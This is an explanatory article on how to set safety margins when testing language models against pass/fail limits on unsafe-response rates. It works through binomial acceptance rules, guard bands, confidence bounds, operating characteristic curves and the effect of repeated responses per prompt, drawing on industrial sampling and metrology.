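# Safety margins for AI models whose outputs vary, under pass/fail threshold tests

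## What a threshold test measures when outputs vary

In AI model testing, a safety margin is the distance between a limit that a model must not exceed and the level its developer aims for or a tester accepts. Large language models need this margin because their outputs vary. A model can refuse a harmful request and then comply with the same request a minute later. In a pass/fail safety test, the tester therefore collects a sample of responses, counts the unsafe ones and compares the result with the limit. A model whose true rate of unsafe responses is close to the limit can pass or fail by chance.

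Inspectors of manufactured goods faced this problem long before AI developers did. *Conformity assessment of processes and lots in the framework of JCGM 106:2012* (Göb, Uhlig and Colson, 2024) traces today's industrial sampling standards to US Army and Navy schemes from World War II, in which an inspector checks some items from a batch and then accepts or rejects the whole batch. Testing language models is a much newer practice. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge".

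Suppose that at most 1% of a model's responses to harmful requests may be unsafe. What a test of this requirement measures depends on how the model generates those responses.

### Why a prompt has a failure rate

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. The software running the model then picks one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. This random selection is called sampling. Suppose that for one harmful request, 97% of the probability is on openings that lead to a refusal and 3% is on openings that lead to an unsafe answer. The model will answer that request unsafely about three times in a hundred, a rate that can't be determined from a single reply.

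Testers can set the temperature and the random seed, which both affect how the software randomly picks tokens. A low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, and a high temperature spreads it out. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token. The random seed is the starting number for the random-number generator, so the same seed should reproduce the same picks if the model's calculations also come out the same each time.

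In practice, a model often gives different outputs for the same prompt even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from an AI company, traces most of this variation to the load on the server. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the chips add up numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order gives slightly different sums, which can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. Engineers can remove this effect, but doing so slows the model down. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a mode of SGLang, a program for serving models, that makes outputs repeatable for a given seed even above temperature zero, but is about 34% slower on average.

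Outside testers cannot always control even the temperature. According to OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models, the temperature setting has no effect on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

Repeatable test results would not settle whether a model is safe. A fixed seed lets anyone reproduce one response, but a user with a different seed may get a different one. Similarly, a test at temperature zero measures the model only at that setting, which customers may not use. Each prompt therefore has a failure rate, which is the probability that the model's response is unsafe under stated conditions. The pass rate is one minus the failure rate. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) gives an example of a prompt with no fixed verdict, a request for a copyrighted passage that drew ten refusals, seven partial answers and three full answers over 20 runs with different temperatures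 and seeds.

Such differences between repeated responses to one prompt are called within-prompt variation. Failure rates also differ between prompts, which is called between-prompt variation. A model's overall failure rate is an average across prompts, so it can hide a few prompts with very high failure rates among many with low ones.

### The steps of a threshold test

In a threshold test, the tester chooses prompts, draws responses, grades them, computes a pass rate and applies an acceptance rule. Each step involves a decision that can change the result. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers several of these decisions. The guide deals mainly with tests of what models can do and excludes refusal testing, but a tester who measures refusals has to make the same choices.

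**Choosing prompts.** The tester has to decide whether a result on 500 harmful requests describes only those requests or estimates the result for all similar requests that users might send. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain, because a different selection of prompts would have given a different score. NIST points out that two models can differ clearly on the fixed set of questions while the evidence is too weak to conclude that they differ on the wider population of requests. For the 1% requirement, the wider population is usually what matters, because a deployed model will also receive requests that weren't in the test.

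**Drawing responses.** The tester chooses the number of responses per prompt and the settings: temperature, the amount of reasoning the model does before it answers, the company that hosts the model, and whether any additional safeguards are switched on. The Network recommends running several trials per prompt, to show the within-prompt variation, and recording every setting. Five hundred responses could come from 500 prompts asked once each or from 50 prompts asked ten times each, and the two designs cost about the same but provide different information.

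**Grading.** The grader is the person or model that labels each response safe or unsafe. In large tests it is commonly another language model applying written criteria, and the Network asks testers to check such a grader against human judgements on a representative sample. Testers also have to decide what the criteria count as unsafe. For the copyright request that Larsen describes, the measured failure rate is 15% if only full answers count as unsafe and 50% if partial answers count too.

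A model's pass rate depends on how repeated answers to the same prompt are combined. Suppose a model answers one prompt ten times and one answer is unsafe. Averaging gives a failure rate of 10% for that prompt. A majority vote counts the prompt as safe, while a rule that fails a prompt on any unsafe answer counts it as unsafe. The example requirement says "at most 1% of responses", so it calls for an average over responses. A requirement that at most 1% of *prompts* ever draw an unsafe response would be far stricter, and it would become harder to meet with every additional repetition.

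**Applying an acceptance rule.** The acceptance rule turns the results into pass or fail. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), sets out the standard vocabulary, which comes from metrology, the science of measurement. A tolerance limit bounds the true value of a property, an acceptance limit bounds the measured value, and the guard band is the interval between them. In the example, the tolerance limit is 1%. If a tester with 500 responses passes any model with five or fewer unsafe ones, the acceptance limit is also 1% and there is no guard band. If the tester allows at most two, the acceptance limit is 0.4% and the guard band is 0.6 percentage points.

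Statistics alone don't determine either limit, and OIML treats the choice of both as a business or policy decision that depends on what happens when a product falls short.

### Three numbers to keep apart

The required threshold, the measured rate and the target level are different quantities, though discussions of pass rates often confuse them. A regulator, a customer or the developer's own policy sets the required threshold, here 1%. It applies to the true failure rate, which nobody can observe directly. The measured rate is the test result. If two responses in 500 are unsafe, it is 0.4%, and a second run of the same test on the same model might well give 0.2% or 0.8%.

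The target level is the true failure rate that the developer aims for in training, before the test. A developer who aims for exactly the 1% threshold will have a model that meets the requirement but still fails many fair tests of it. The target therefore has to be below the threshold, and how far below depends largely on the number of responses and the acceptance rule.

A measured rate of 0.4% therefore does not establish a margin of 0.6 points. The true rate may be below 0.4% or above 1%.

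### Behaviour thresholds and capability thresholds

The 1% requirement is a behaviour threshold. It limits how often a model does something it should not do. Safety policies also use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer must add safeguards or hold back release. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an official who fears that software developers employed at a power plant or similar facility could use AI to attack it. One possible threshold in this example is the ability to write code that spreads through the facility's network and causes damage 10% of the time.

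Chance affects a capability test as it does a refusal test, since the model will succeed on some attempts and not on others. But unlike on a refusal test, a low score is the reassuring result, and a model can score low because it lacks the ability or because the tester failed to bring it out. An unclear instruction, too little time to reason, or a refusal that a differently worded prompt would have avoided all lower the score and so make the model look safer than it is.

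Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full ability, or its worst behaviour, during a test. The Network warns that without it, testers can underestimate abilities that a model has but does not show under default settings. Testers can also underestimate harmful behaviour if the harmful prompts are too mild. Capability tests are more prone to this error because ordinary carelessness, such as a badly formatted task, tends to produce a low score, which is the result the developer hopes for.

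Gekker and colleagues also want the threshold set while the test is being designed, and stated clearly enough that experts can later agree on whether a model has crossed it. Disagreements about what "10% of the time" means are much easier to resolve before anyone knows the score.

### False passes and false fails

A test on a sample can pass a model whose true rate is worse than the threshold (a false pass) or fail a model whose true rate is better (a false fail). Both errors can happen even when the test is run exactly as planned.

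The figures here assume, for simplicity, that each response is an independent draw with the same chance of being unsafe. Under the rule that allows five unsafe responses in 500, a model with a true failure rate of 1.5% passes about 24% of the time. A model with a true rate of 0.8%, which meets the requirement, fails about 21% of the time. Tightening the rule to two unsafe responses cuts the first model's chance of passing to about 2% but raises the second model's chance of failing to about 76%. With the number of responses fixed, changing the threshold to make one error less likely makes the other more likely.

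False passes and false fails harm different people. Göb and colleagues write that in industrial inspection, the consumer suffers when an inspector wrongly accepts a batch and the producer suffers when the inspector wrongly rejects one, hence the textbook terms "consumer's risk" and "producer's risk". For a language model, most of the immediate burden of a false fail falls on the developer, who has to train the model further, repeat tests and delay the release. A false pass harms users, and often people who never used the model, such as the victims of a cyberattack it helped to prepare.

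Gekker and colleagues point out that an overly strict test harms the public too, because it withholds a model's benefits and may lead people to stop trusting the test and disregard it when a real danger appears. Still, a developer that chooses the acceptance rule for its own model is trading off its own losses against other people's.

The 24% is the chance that a model with a true rate of 1.5% passes, not the chance that a model that has passed is over the limit. The second probability depends on the mix of models tested. If half have a true rate of 1.5% and half have 0.3%, about 19% of those that pass will be over the limit. If only one in ten has the 1.5% rate, the share is under 3%. Göb and colleagues regard the two kinds of probability as complementary. The chance of passing at a given true rate helps in designing a test, while the chance that an accepted item is bad helps in judging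 a result but requires some prior knowledge of quality.

### What a confidence bound means

A measured rate alone does not show how much chance may have affected it. *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness* (2026) notes that performance on a test sample is only an estimate of true performance, and that another sample would probably give a slightly different result. A confidence bound expresses that uncertainty as a limit on the true rate. For a failure rate, the upper bound matters most because the concern is that the true rate is higher than the measured rate.

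In the test with two unsafe responses in 500, the measured rate is 0.4% and the 95% upper confidence bound is about 1.25%. The bound falls there because, if the true rate were 1.25%, a test of 500 responses would produce two or fewer failures only about one time in twenty, and at higher rates that result would be even rarer. Rates above 1.25% are therefore hard to reconcile with the data, but a rate of 1.1% is not, so this model may well fail the 1% requirement even though its measured rate is less than half the threshold.

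The 95% means that if a tester repeated the whole test many times and computed a bound each time, at least 95% of the bounds would be at or above the true rate. It does not mean that this particular model's true rate has a 95% chance of being below 1.25%, which would again require prior knowledge of the models under test. The bound accounts only for random variation in sampling, so it is valid only if the grader's labels are correct and the prompts are a fair sample of the requests that matter.

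A tester can require the upper bound, not just the measured failure rate, to be at or below 1%. The model with two failures in 500 would then fail. To pass, it would need fewer failures or the same failure rate over a longer test.

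## Calculating the margin from the number of trials

The margin a model needs to pass reliably depends on the required threshold, the number of trials and the risks of error that the tester and the developer will accept. A trial here is one response that a grader labels safe or unsafe. Like the earlier figures, the calculations below assume that trials are independent and have the same failure rate. Real tests often break this assumption because repeated answers to one prompt tend to be similar, and the margin then usually has to be larger. When the assumption holds, the number of unsafe responses follows the binomial distribution, which also describes the number of heads in repeated tosses of a biased coin.

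### Three acceptance rules

The simplest rule, a bare comparison, passes a model if its measured failure rate is at or below the required threshold. With a 1% threshold and 1,000 trials, a model passes if ten or fewer responses are unsafe. A model whose true failure rate is exactly 1% produces ten unsafe responses on average and passes about 58% of the time. More trials don't make its result more predictable. It passes 74% of tests with 100 trials, 53% with 10,000 and 51% with 100,000. The chance stays above one half because a result exactly at the limit counts as a pass, and because at low failure rates a count just below the average is more common than one just above it.

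Metrologists call the bare comparison "simple acceptance" or "shared risk", since the producer and the user agree to share the consequences of wrong decisions. OIML puts the chance of a wrong decision at up to 50% when the measured value is very close to the limit. The parties therefore usually require the measurement to be fairly precise. One rule for checking measuring instruments caps the expanded uncertainty, which is twice the typical size of the chance error, at a third of the largest error allowed for the instrument. Similarly, capping the expanded uncertainty at a third of the 1% limit would require about 3,600 trials.

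Guidance on AI safety also compares scores with thresholds without adding a margin. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is about structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. In one of its examples, a system has an estimated risk score of 0.18 and the organisation's threshold is 0.25. The system is accepted for deployment because its score is below the threshold.

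The example gives neither a number of trials nor an interval around the score, and the decision depends on both. Suppose the score is the share of trials that went wrong. Nine failures in 50 trials and 36 failures in 200 trials both give 0.18. The 95% upper confidence bound is about 0.29 with 50 trials and about 0.23 with 200, so only the 200-trial test supports the claim that the true rate is below 0.25. A system with a true rate of exactly 0.25 would score 0.18 or lower in about 16% of 50-trial tests. The example is only a short illustration, and elsewhere in the paper Lee and colleagues ask for a risk rate at or below the threshold within a statistical confidence interval.

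A stricter rule passes a model only if the upper confidence bound on its failure rate is at or below the threshold. With 1,000 trials and a 1% threshold, a model passes with four or fewer unsafe responses, because four give a 95% upper bound of 0.91% and five give 1.05%. A model with a true failure rate of exactly 1% passes only 2.9% of the time. *Noisy but Valid* (2026), a paper on certifying language models, treats the decision as a hypothesis test. The tester assumes that the true failure rate exceeds the threshold and certifies the model only if the results would be unlikely under that assumption, which puts the burden of proof on the developer.

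A tester can also compare the measured rate with an acceptance limit that includes a guard band. With 1,000 trials, an acceptance limit of 0.4% gives the same decisions as the confidence-bound rule, because both allow up to four unsafe responses.

The two approaches differ if the tester fixes the guard band regardless of the number of trials. Suppose the tester always sets the acceptance limit at half the 1% threshold, or 0.5%. A model with a true rate of 1% then passes about 40% of tests with 200 trials, 7% of tests with 1,000 and almost none with 10,000. A fixed guard band therefore gives little protection in a short test and fails good models unnecessarily in a long one.

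### The exact calculation

Let n be the number of trials, p the true failure rate and c the largest number of unsafe responses that the rule allows. The chance of passing is then:

P(pass) = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 0, 1, …, c

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n responses are unsafe, and each term of the sum is the chance that exactly i responses are unsafe.

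The tester sets p to the required threshold and finds the largest c for which the sum is no more than the tolerated risk of a false pass. With 1,000 trials and p at 1%, the sum is 2.9% for c = 4 and 6.6% for c = 5, so a tester who tolerates a 5% risk can allow up to four unsafe responses. A model at exactly 1% strictly still meets the requirement, but the calculation uses that rate as the worst case because any model with a higher failure rate is less likely to pass.

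The same sum gives the confidence bound. After the test, the tester sets c to the number of unsafe responses and finds the value of p at which the sum equals 5%. This value is called the Clopper–Pearson upper bound, after Clopper and Pearson, who published the method in 1934. *Available Guardrails* (2026), which deals with certifying machine-learning systems, uses the bound to plan tests. The bound is below the threshold exactly when the number of errors is small enough, so a developer who assumes a true error rate can calculate the chance of certification before running the test.

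*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) writes the Clopper–Pearson bound as a quantile of the beta distribution, a form that ordinary spreadsheets can calculate. The paper applies it to guardrails, which here are language models that screen for attacks, and counts the attacks they miss among a set of malicious examples. For k unsafe responses in n trials, the 95% upper bound in spreadsheet notation is:

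upper bound = BETA.INV(0.95, k + 1, n − k)

For four unsafe responses in 1,000 trials, this gives 0.913%.

The number of unsafe responses allowed is a whole number, so it rises in steps as trials are added. At a 1% threshold and a 5% risk of a false pass, a model with no unsafe responses can pass only if the test has at least 299 trials, the smallest number for which 0.99ⁿ is below 5%. The rule allows one unsafe response starting at 473 trials, two at 628, three at 773, four at 913 and five at 1,049. *CORE-RL* (2026) does the same calculation for control programs trained by reinforcement learning. With a threshold of 5% and 90% confidence, about 45 trials without a failure are enough.

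Because the number of unsafe responses allowed rises in steps, tests with 913 and 1,000 trials both allow four. The 87 extra trials give the model more chances to fail, which reduces the risk of a false pass from 5.0% to 2.9%. This benefits the public, but a developer who is free to choose the length of the test would have a slightly better chance of passing with 913 trials.

### The developer's further margin

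A guard band limits false passes but doesn't ensure that a good model passes. For example, a model whose true rate of unsafe responses is 0.4%, two and a half times better than the requirement, fails 37% of the time in a test that allows four unsafe responses in 1,000 trials. It fails this often because its true rate equals the acceptance limit.

The developer therefore needs a further margin below the acceptance limit. Its size depends on how often the developer is willing to see a good model fail. For a 5% risk of a false fail, the developer looks for the true rate at which the chance of passing is 95%. The beta distribution gives this target level as well:

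target level = BETA.INV(0.05, c + 1, n − c)

With 1,000 trials and four unsafe responses allowed, the target level is 0.197%. The full margin is about 0.80 percentage points, made up of a 0.60-point guard band in the acceptance rule and 0.20 points added by the developer. The tester, or whoever else writes the rule, sets the guard band based on the risk of a false pass, and the developer sets the rest based on how serious a failed test would be. A developer who accepts a 20% chance of failing could aim for 0.31% under the same rule.

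The table gives the exact figures for five test plans with a 1% threshold. Two plans have no guard band and use the bare comparison, while the other three limit the risk of a false pass to 5%. In every row, the target level is the true failure rate at which the model passes 95% of the time, and the columns to its right give the chance of passing at other true rates.

| Trials | Unsafe allowed | Guard band (points) | Target level | True rate 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 1% | 1.5% |
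|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | none | 0.618% | >99.9% | >99.9% | 98.7% | 90.2% | 58.3% | 11.7% |
| 10,000 | 100 | none | 0.851% | >99.9% | >99.9% | >99.9% | >99.9% | 52.7% | <0.1% |
| 299 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.017% | 74.1% | 55.0% | 22.3% | 12.2% | 5.0% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.197% | 99.6% | 94.8% | 44.0% | 17.2% | 2.9% | <0.1% |
| 10,000 | 83 | 0.17 | 0.696% | >99.9% | >99.9% | >99.9% | 94.4% | 4.6% | <0.1% |

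The number of trials determines how much safer than the requirement the developer has to make the model. To pass reliably with 299 trials, the model has to be about 58 times safer, with one unsafe response in roughly 5,800. With 1,000 trials it has to be about five times safer, and with 10,000 trials only about 1.4 times. All three tests are about equally likely to fail a model at the threshold, but the longer tests fail far fewer models that meet the requirement. A model whose true rate of unsafe responses is 0.5% meets the requirement comfortably, yet it fails the 299-trial test 78% of the time and almost never fails the 10,000-trial test.

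In the zero-failure test, the acceptance limit is 0%, so the guard band takes up the whole margin below the threshold and leaves no room for a target below that limit. This is still the shortest test that can support the 1% requirement at this level of risk. It is far too short for much rarer harms. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a limit of 0.1% needs about 3,000 clean trials.

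### Operating characteristic curves

The method comes from acceptance sampling, which is used in industry to inspect batches. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter, defines a plan by the number of items to inspect (n in the calculation above) and the largest number of defective items at which the inspector still accepts the batch (c). Inspectors describe a plan with an operating characteristic curve, which plots the chance of acceptance against the true share of defective items. Each row of the table gives several points on one curve.

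A perfect test would accept every model up to the threshold and reject every model beyond it, so its curve would drop vertically at 1%. The curve for a real test falls gradually. With 1,000 trials and four unsafe responses allowed, the chance of passing falls from 95% at a true rate of 0.197% to 5% at 0.913%. With 10,000 trials and 83 allowed, the same fall occurs between 0.696% and 0.995%.

An industrial plan specifies two quality levels. *Using OC curves to balance cost and risk*, a guide on the US Air Force Institute of Technology's website, calls them the acceptable quality limit and the rejectable quality limit. The plan should nearly always accept a batch at the acceptable limit and nearly always reject one at the rejectable limit. Batches in between may be accepted or rejected. According to the guide, people who ignore the size of the gap between the limits misjudge the risk. The requirement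 that at most 1% of responses be unsafe gives only the rejectable limit. The developer has to supply the acceptable limit, which is the target level, and the two limits determine how long the test has to be.

The 5% risks in the table are a choice. CQE Academy's *Acceptance Sampling* (2019), training notes for quality engineers, gives 5% as the most common target for the producer's risk and 10% for the consumer's risk. With 1,000 trials, a 10% risk of a false pass would allow five unsafe responses and raise the developer's target level to 0.26%. This custom gives the consumer the larger risk, which seems hard to justify for dangerous models. A factory's customer can often return a bad batch, but people harmed by such a model have no similar remedy.

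### The normal approximation

For a large number of trials, the normal distribution, or bell curve, gives nearly the same answers as the binomial and makes it easier to see what determines the margin. The measured failure rate varies around the true rate with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). A normally distributed result falls more than 1.645 standard errors below its average 5% of the time. If p₀ is the required threshold, the guard band that limits false passes to 5% is therefore:

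guard band ≈ 1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

The developer's further margin has the same form, with the target level p₁ in place of the threshold. Adding the two gives the full margin:

p₀ − p₁ ≈ 1.645 × [√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + √(p₁(1 − p₁))] / √n

The multiplier in the guard band depends on the risk of a false pass that the tester tolerates. For a 10% risk, it is 1.282 instead of 1.645.

The approximate guard band is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trials, so halving it takes four times as many trials. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 trials shrinks it from 0.52 to 0.16 points, a factor of about 3.2. The full margin in the exact calculation shrinks a little more slowly, from 0.80 to 0.30 points, partly because the target level moves closer to the threshold as the test gets longer, and a model with a higher failure rate has a more variable result.

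The approximation becomes unreliable when the test allows few failures. For 10,000 trials it gives a target level of 0.699%, close to the exact 0.696%. For 1,000 trials it gives 0.23% instead of 0.20%, so a developer who relied on it would fail somewhat more often than planned. For 299 trials it gives about 0.003%, roughly a sixth of the correct value. Below 268 trials it gives a negative acceptance limit. Because a spreadsheet can do the exact calculation, the approximation is mainly useful for rough planning.

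Rearranged, the formula gives the number of trials for a chosen target level:

n ≈ (1.645 × [√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + √(p₁(1 − p₁))] / (p₀ − p₁))²

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), a paper on testing safety-related AI systems, considers a system whose true failure rate is about half the permitted rate and limits both kinds of error. For the 1% requirement, the target is then 0.5%, and the formula gives about 3,100 trials with both risks at 5%. A target of 0.8% takes about 24,000 trials, and a target of 0.9% about 102,000. A developer who has trouble lowering the failure rate can therefore run a longer test instead, but the number of trials rises steeply as the target gets closer to the threshold.

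*CORE-RL* describes the same steep rise and suggests adding trials only while the early results still allow certification. This can save many trials on models that are clearly unfit. However, the tester has to fix the procedure in advance and calculate the risk for the procedure as a whole, because each additional chance to pass raises the risk of a false pass. For example, a developer might be allowed to take the 299-trial test and, after a failure, a fresh 1,000-trial test that allows up to four unsafe responses. A model with a true rate of 1% would then pass one of the tests 7.7% of the time, although each test alone keeps the risk below 5%.

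### Guard bands in measurement standards

In metrology, the uncertainty usually comes from the measuring instrument. OIML's guide reproduces a document by a joint committee of international measurement organisations, JCGM 106, which sets the guard band as a multiple of the expanded uncertainty. The guide cites ISO 14253-1, an international standard for checking the dimensions of manufactured parts. As OIML described it in 2012, the standard's default guard band equals the expanded uncertainty, or two standard uncertainties. If the measurement errors are normally distributed, an accepted part then has at most a 2.3% chance of being outside its limits.

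The same default can apply to the 1% requirement. With 10,000 trials, the standard uncertainty at the threshold is about 0.1 percentage points, so the guard band is 0.2 points and the tester can allow 80 unsafe responses. By the exact calculation, a model with a true rate of 1% passes this test 2.2% of the time. The main difference from a workshop measurement is that the tester of a language model can reduce the uncertainty at will by collecting more responses.

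A guard band can also move the limit to the lenient side. In OIML's example, police use radar to measure a car's speed where the limit is 100 km/h. To be at least 99.9% sure that the driver was speeding, they should issue a ticket only if the measured speed is about 107 km/h or more. OIML calls this guarded rejection, and it suits decisions in which the accuser has to prove that someone has broken a limit. Guarded acceptance, which moves the limit to the strict side, suits decisions in which the producer has to prove that the product complies.

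The choice of direction decides whether a model with a middling result passes. In a test with 1,000 trials, four or fewer unsafe responses are good evidence at the 5% level that the true rate is below 1%, and 16 or more are equally good evidence that it is above 1%. A result from five to 15 establishes neither. A model with ten unsafe responses would therefore fail if the regulator requires proof of safety, but pass if the regulator requires proof of danger.

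*Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (Platte, Thomanek and colleagues, 2026) applies the JCGM 106 idea to only part of its decision rule. The researchers tested models that use a smartphone's magnetic sensor to locate a person in a mine. They trained the same kind of model many times, since a single training run can turn out unusually well or badly. When they tested the models again 34 months later, part of the mine was no longer accessible, so they limited how often a model could place a person there. A model that guessed at random would place a person there 55.8% of the time. They set the limit at half that, 27.9%, and called the difference a guard band.

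This is a fixed guard band, since Platte and colleagues did not derive the factor of one half from the uncertainty of the result. The ceiling is clearly stricter than chance, but the protection it gives depends on how many runs they made.

Their other criterion concerns precision, a measure of how often the model's answers are correct. The level of precision that 95% of training runs exceed must be several times the level of chance. Platte and colleagues acknowledge that this criterion is "unguarded" because it uses the estimate alone, and they calculate that a guarded version needs at least 59 runs. If 5% of runs are worse than some level, the chance that 59 runs all miss that 5% is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%, so the worst of the 59 can serve as a 95% lower bound on that level. Going from 30 runs to 59 would increase the computing time from roughly 11 hours to 22 on one graphics processor.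 Each set of repeated runs behind their verdicts had at least 71 runs, and even the worst run in each set was above the required level, so the missing guard band didn't change those verdicts.

### Instability at approval thresholds

*Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) presents a theorem about how pass/fail decisions behave close to a threshold. The paper studies C_pk, an index that manufacturers use to approve suppliers and release products. C_pk is the distance from the process average to the nearer specification limit, divided by three standard deviations. A higher value means fewer defective parts, and a common rule approves a process if the C_pk measured on a sample is at least 1.33.

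Jiang and Yang prove that for a large sample of n parts, the chance of approval is approximately:

P(approval) ≈ Φ(√n × (C − C₀)/σ)

C is the true index, C₀ is the threshold, σ describes the size of the chance error in the measured index, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. When the true index equals the threshold, the expression inside the brackets is zero, so the chance of approval is one half, however large the sample. The range around the threshold where decisions are unstable narrows in proportion to 1/√n.

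The proof assumes that the measured index is approximately normal in large samples and that the process is not centred exactly between its two specification limits. A language model's measured failure rate is also approximately normal in large samples, so the 58% for 1,000 trials falls towards 50% as the number of trials grows, for the same reason. The "instability" persists only for a process exactly at the threshold, because a large enough sample makes the right decision almost certain at any fixed distance from it.

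OIML's guide already gave the 50% figure in 2012. Jiang and Yang add a formula for the width of the unstable zone and evidence of how often real processes fall within it. They analysed 880 dimensions of manufactured parts, each measured 32 times. For each dimension, they drew 5,000 new samples from those measurements and counted how often the decision changed. More than half of the dimensions got the same decision practically every time, but for 7.8% of all dimensions, the less common decision came up in more than a fifth of the samples. About 11% had a measured index within 0.29 of the threshold, the distance at which the chance of a wrong decision is about 5%.

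Jiang and Yang correct the approval limit by adding a margin of κ/√n. If a process at the threshold should pass only 5% of the time, κ is 1.645σ. With 32 measurements and σ close to 1, the margin is 0.29, which raises the limit for the measured index from 1.33 to about 1.62. For a failure rate, σ is √(p₀(1 − p₀)), and the margin is the guard band of the normal approximation, 0.52 percentage points for 1,000 trials. Jiang and Yang also compare the uncorrected rule to one based on a lower confidence bound. With few measurements, the confidence-bound rule requires a higher true index for the same chance of approval, but the two rules converge as the sample grows.

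Jiang and Yang present the margin as a measure of the risk that the uncorrected rule doesn't show. They leave the choice of rule to contracts, costs and regulation, and do not recommend that every manufacturer replace 1.33 with a higher fixed limit. The corrected rule gives suppliers the same problem that a guard band gives language-model developers. A process with a true index of 1.62 easily meets the original requirement but passes the corrected rule only about half the time. By the paper's formula for the chance error, which grows with the index, a supplier needs a true index of roughly 2.05 to pass 95% of the time.

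## How variation between samples and prompts changes the margin

The calculations so far assume independent trials. This holds if the tester draws prompts at random from a very large population and asks each prompt once, but it usually fails if the tester asks each prompt several times. A test with 10,000 responses to 1,000 prompts can be as informative as 10,000 independent trials or only as informative as 1,000, depending on how similar the responses to each prompt are.

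### Two models that both fail 1% of the time

Suppose two models both respond unsafely to 1% of harmful prompts. Model A always fails on 1% of the prompts and never fails on the others. Model B has a 1% chance of failing on each prompt.

Suppose a tester runs the same 1,000 prompts twice, collecting one response per prompt each time. Model A gets the same result both times because the same prompts fail. Model B's measured failure rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.31 percentage points, so 0.7% on one run and 1.3% on another would not be unusual.

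Model A's result repeats exactly only when the prompts stay the same. Another 1,000 prompts would include more or fewer of the prompts on which it always fails, so its measured rate also varies between sets of prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.31 points. If the tester uses new prompts and samples one response to each, the two models' results vary equally and the tester can't tell the models apart.

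If the tester collects ten responses per prompt, the standard deviation for model B falls to 0.10 points, because the test now contains 10,000 independent trials. For model A it stays at 0.31 points, because the nine extra responses to each prompt only repeat the first.

Most real models are probably somewhere in between. Model C, for example, fails 20% of the time on 5% of prompts and never on the rest, so its average failure rate is again 1%.

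### The variance of a pass rate

Let pᵢ be the failure rate of prompt i, and let p be the average failure rate over all the prompts the tester might have drawn. If the tester samples k responses to prompt i, the share that are unsafe has mean pᵢ and variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/k. Because pᵢ also differs between prompts, the result for one randomly drawn prompt has variance V_between + V_within/k, by the law of total variance. V_between is the variance of pᵢ around p across prompts, and V_within is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

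The measured failure rate is the average over n independently drawn prompts, which divides the variance by n:

Var(measured rate) = V_between/n + V_within/(n × k)

The pass rate has the same variance. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls the between-prompt part of this variance "data noise" and the within-prompt part "prediction noise". More prompts reduce both parts, but more responses per prompt reduce only the within-prompt part.

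V_between and V_within add up to p(1 − p). So with one response per prompt, the variance is p(1 − p)/n no matter how the failures are spread over the prompts, and the exact binomial calculation still holds. V_within is zero for model A, and V_between is zero for model B. For model C, V_between is 0.0019 and V_within is 0.0080. The table gives the resulting standard deviations in percentage points.

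| Test | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same 1,000 prompts again, one response each | 0 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 fresh prompts, one response each | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 fresh prompts, ten responses each | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 10,000 fresh prompts, one response each | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Statisticians call the share of the total variance that is between prompts the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 1 for model A, 0 for model B and about 0.19 for model C. It gives the number of independent trials that would be equally informative:

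effective trials = n × k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Ten responses to each of 1,000 prompts give as much information as 10,000 independent trials for model B, about 3,700 for model C and 1,000 for model A. Even with unlimited responses per prompt, the equivalent number of independent trials can't exceed n/ρ, where n is the number of prompts and ρ is the correlation between results on the same prompt. For model C, that limit is about 5,200.

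### The effect on the margin

With 10,000 independent trials and a 1% threshold, the tester could allow up to 83 unsafe responses, and a model with a true failure rate of exactly 1% would pass 4.6% of the time. If the 10,000 responses come from 1,000 prompts with ten responses each, model B still passes 4.6% of the time, but model C passes about 16% of the time and model A 33%. Model A passes whenever the sample contains eight or fewer of the prompts on which it always fails.

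To bring the risk of a false pass back to about 5%, the tester has to widen the guard band. In the normal approximation, the band grows by a factor of √(1 + (k − 1) × ρ), from 0.16 to 0.27 points for model C. For model A, the tester has to use the calculation for 1,000 trials, which allows four failing prompts. A developer whose model fails the way model A does therefore has to make it about five times safer than the requirement instead of 1.4 times, even though the test still has 10,000 responses.

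The test results provide some evidence of how failures are distributed across prompts. Suppose that 80 of the 10,000 responses are unsafe. If they come from 80 different prompts, they look like independent trials, the 95% upper bound is about 0.96%, and the model passes. If they come from eight prompts that failed all ten times, the test contains eight failures in 1,000 trials, the upper bound is about 1.44%, and the model should fail. Reporting only "80 of 10,000" hides this difference. Using the number of prompts as the number of trials is the cautious choice, because between-prompt variation cannot raise the variance above p(1 − p)/n, where p is the failure rate and n is the number of prompts.

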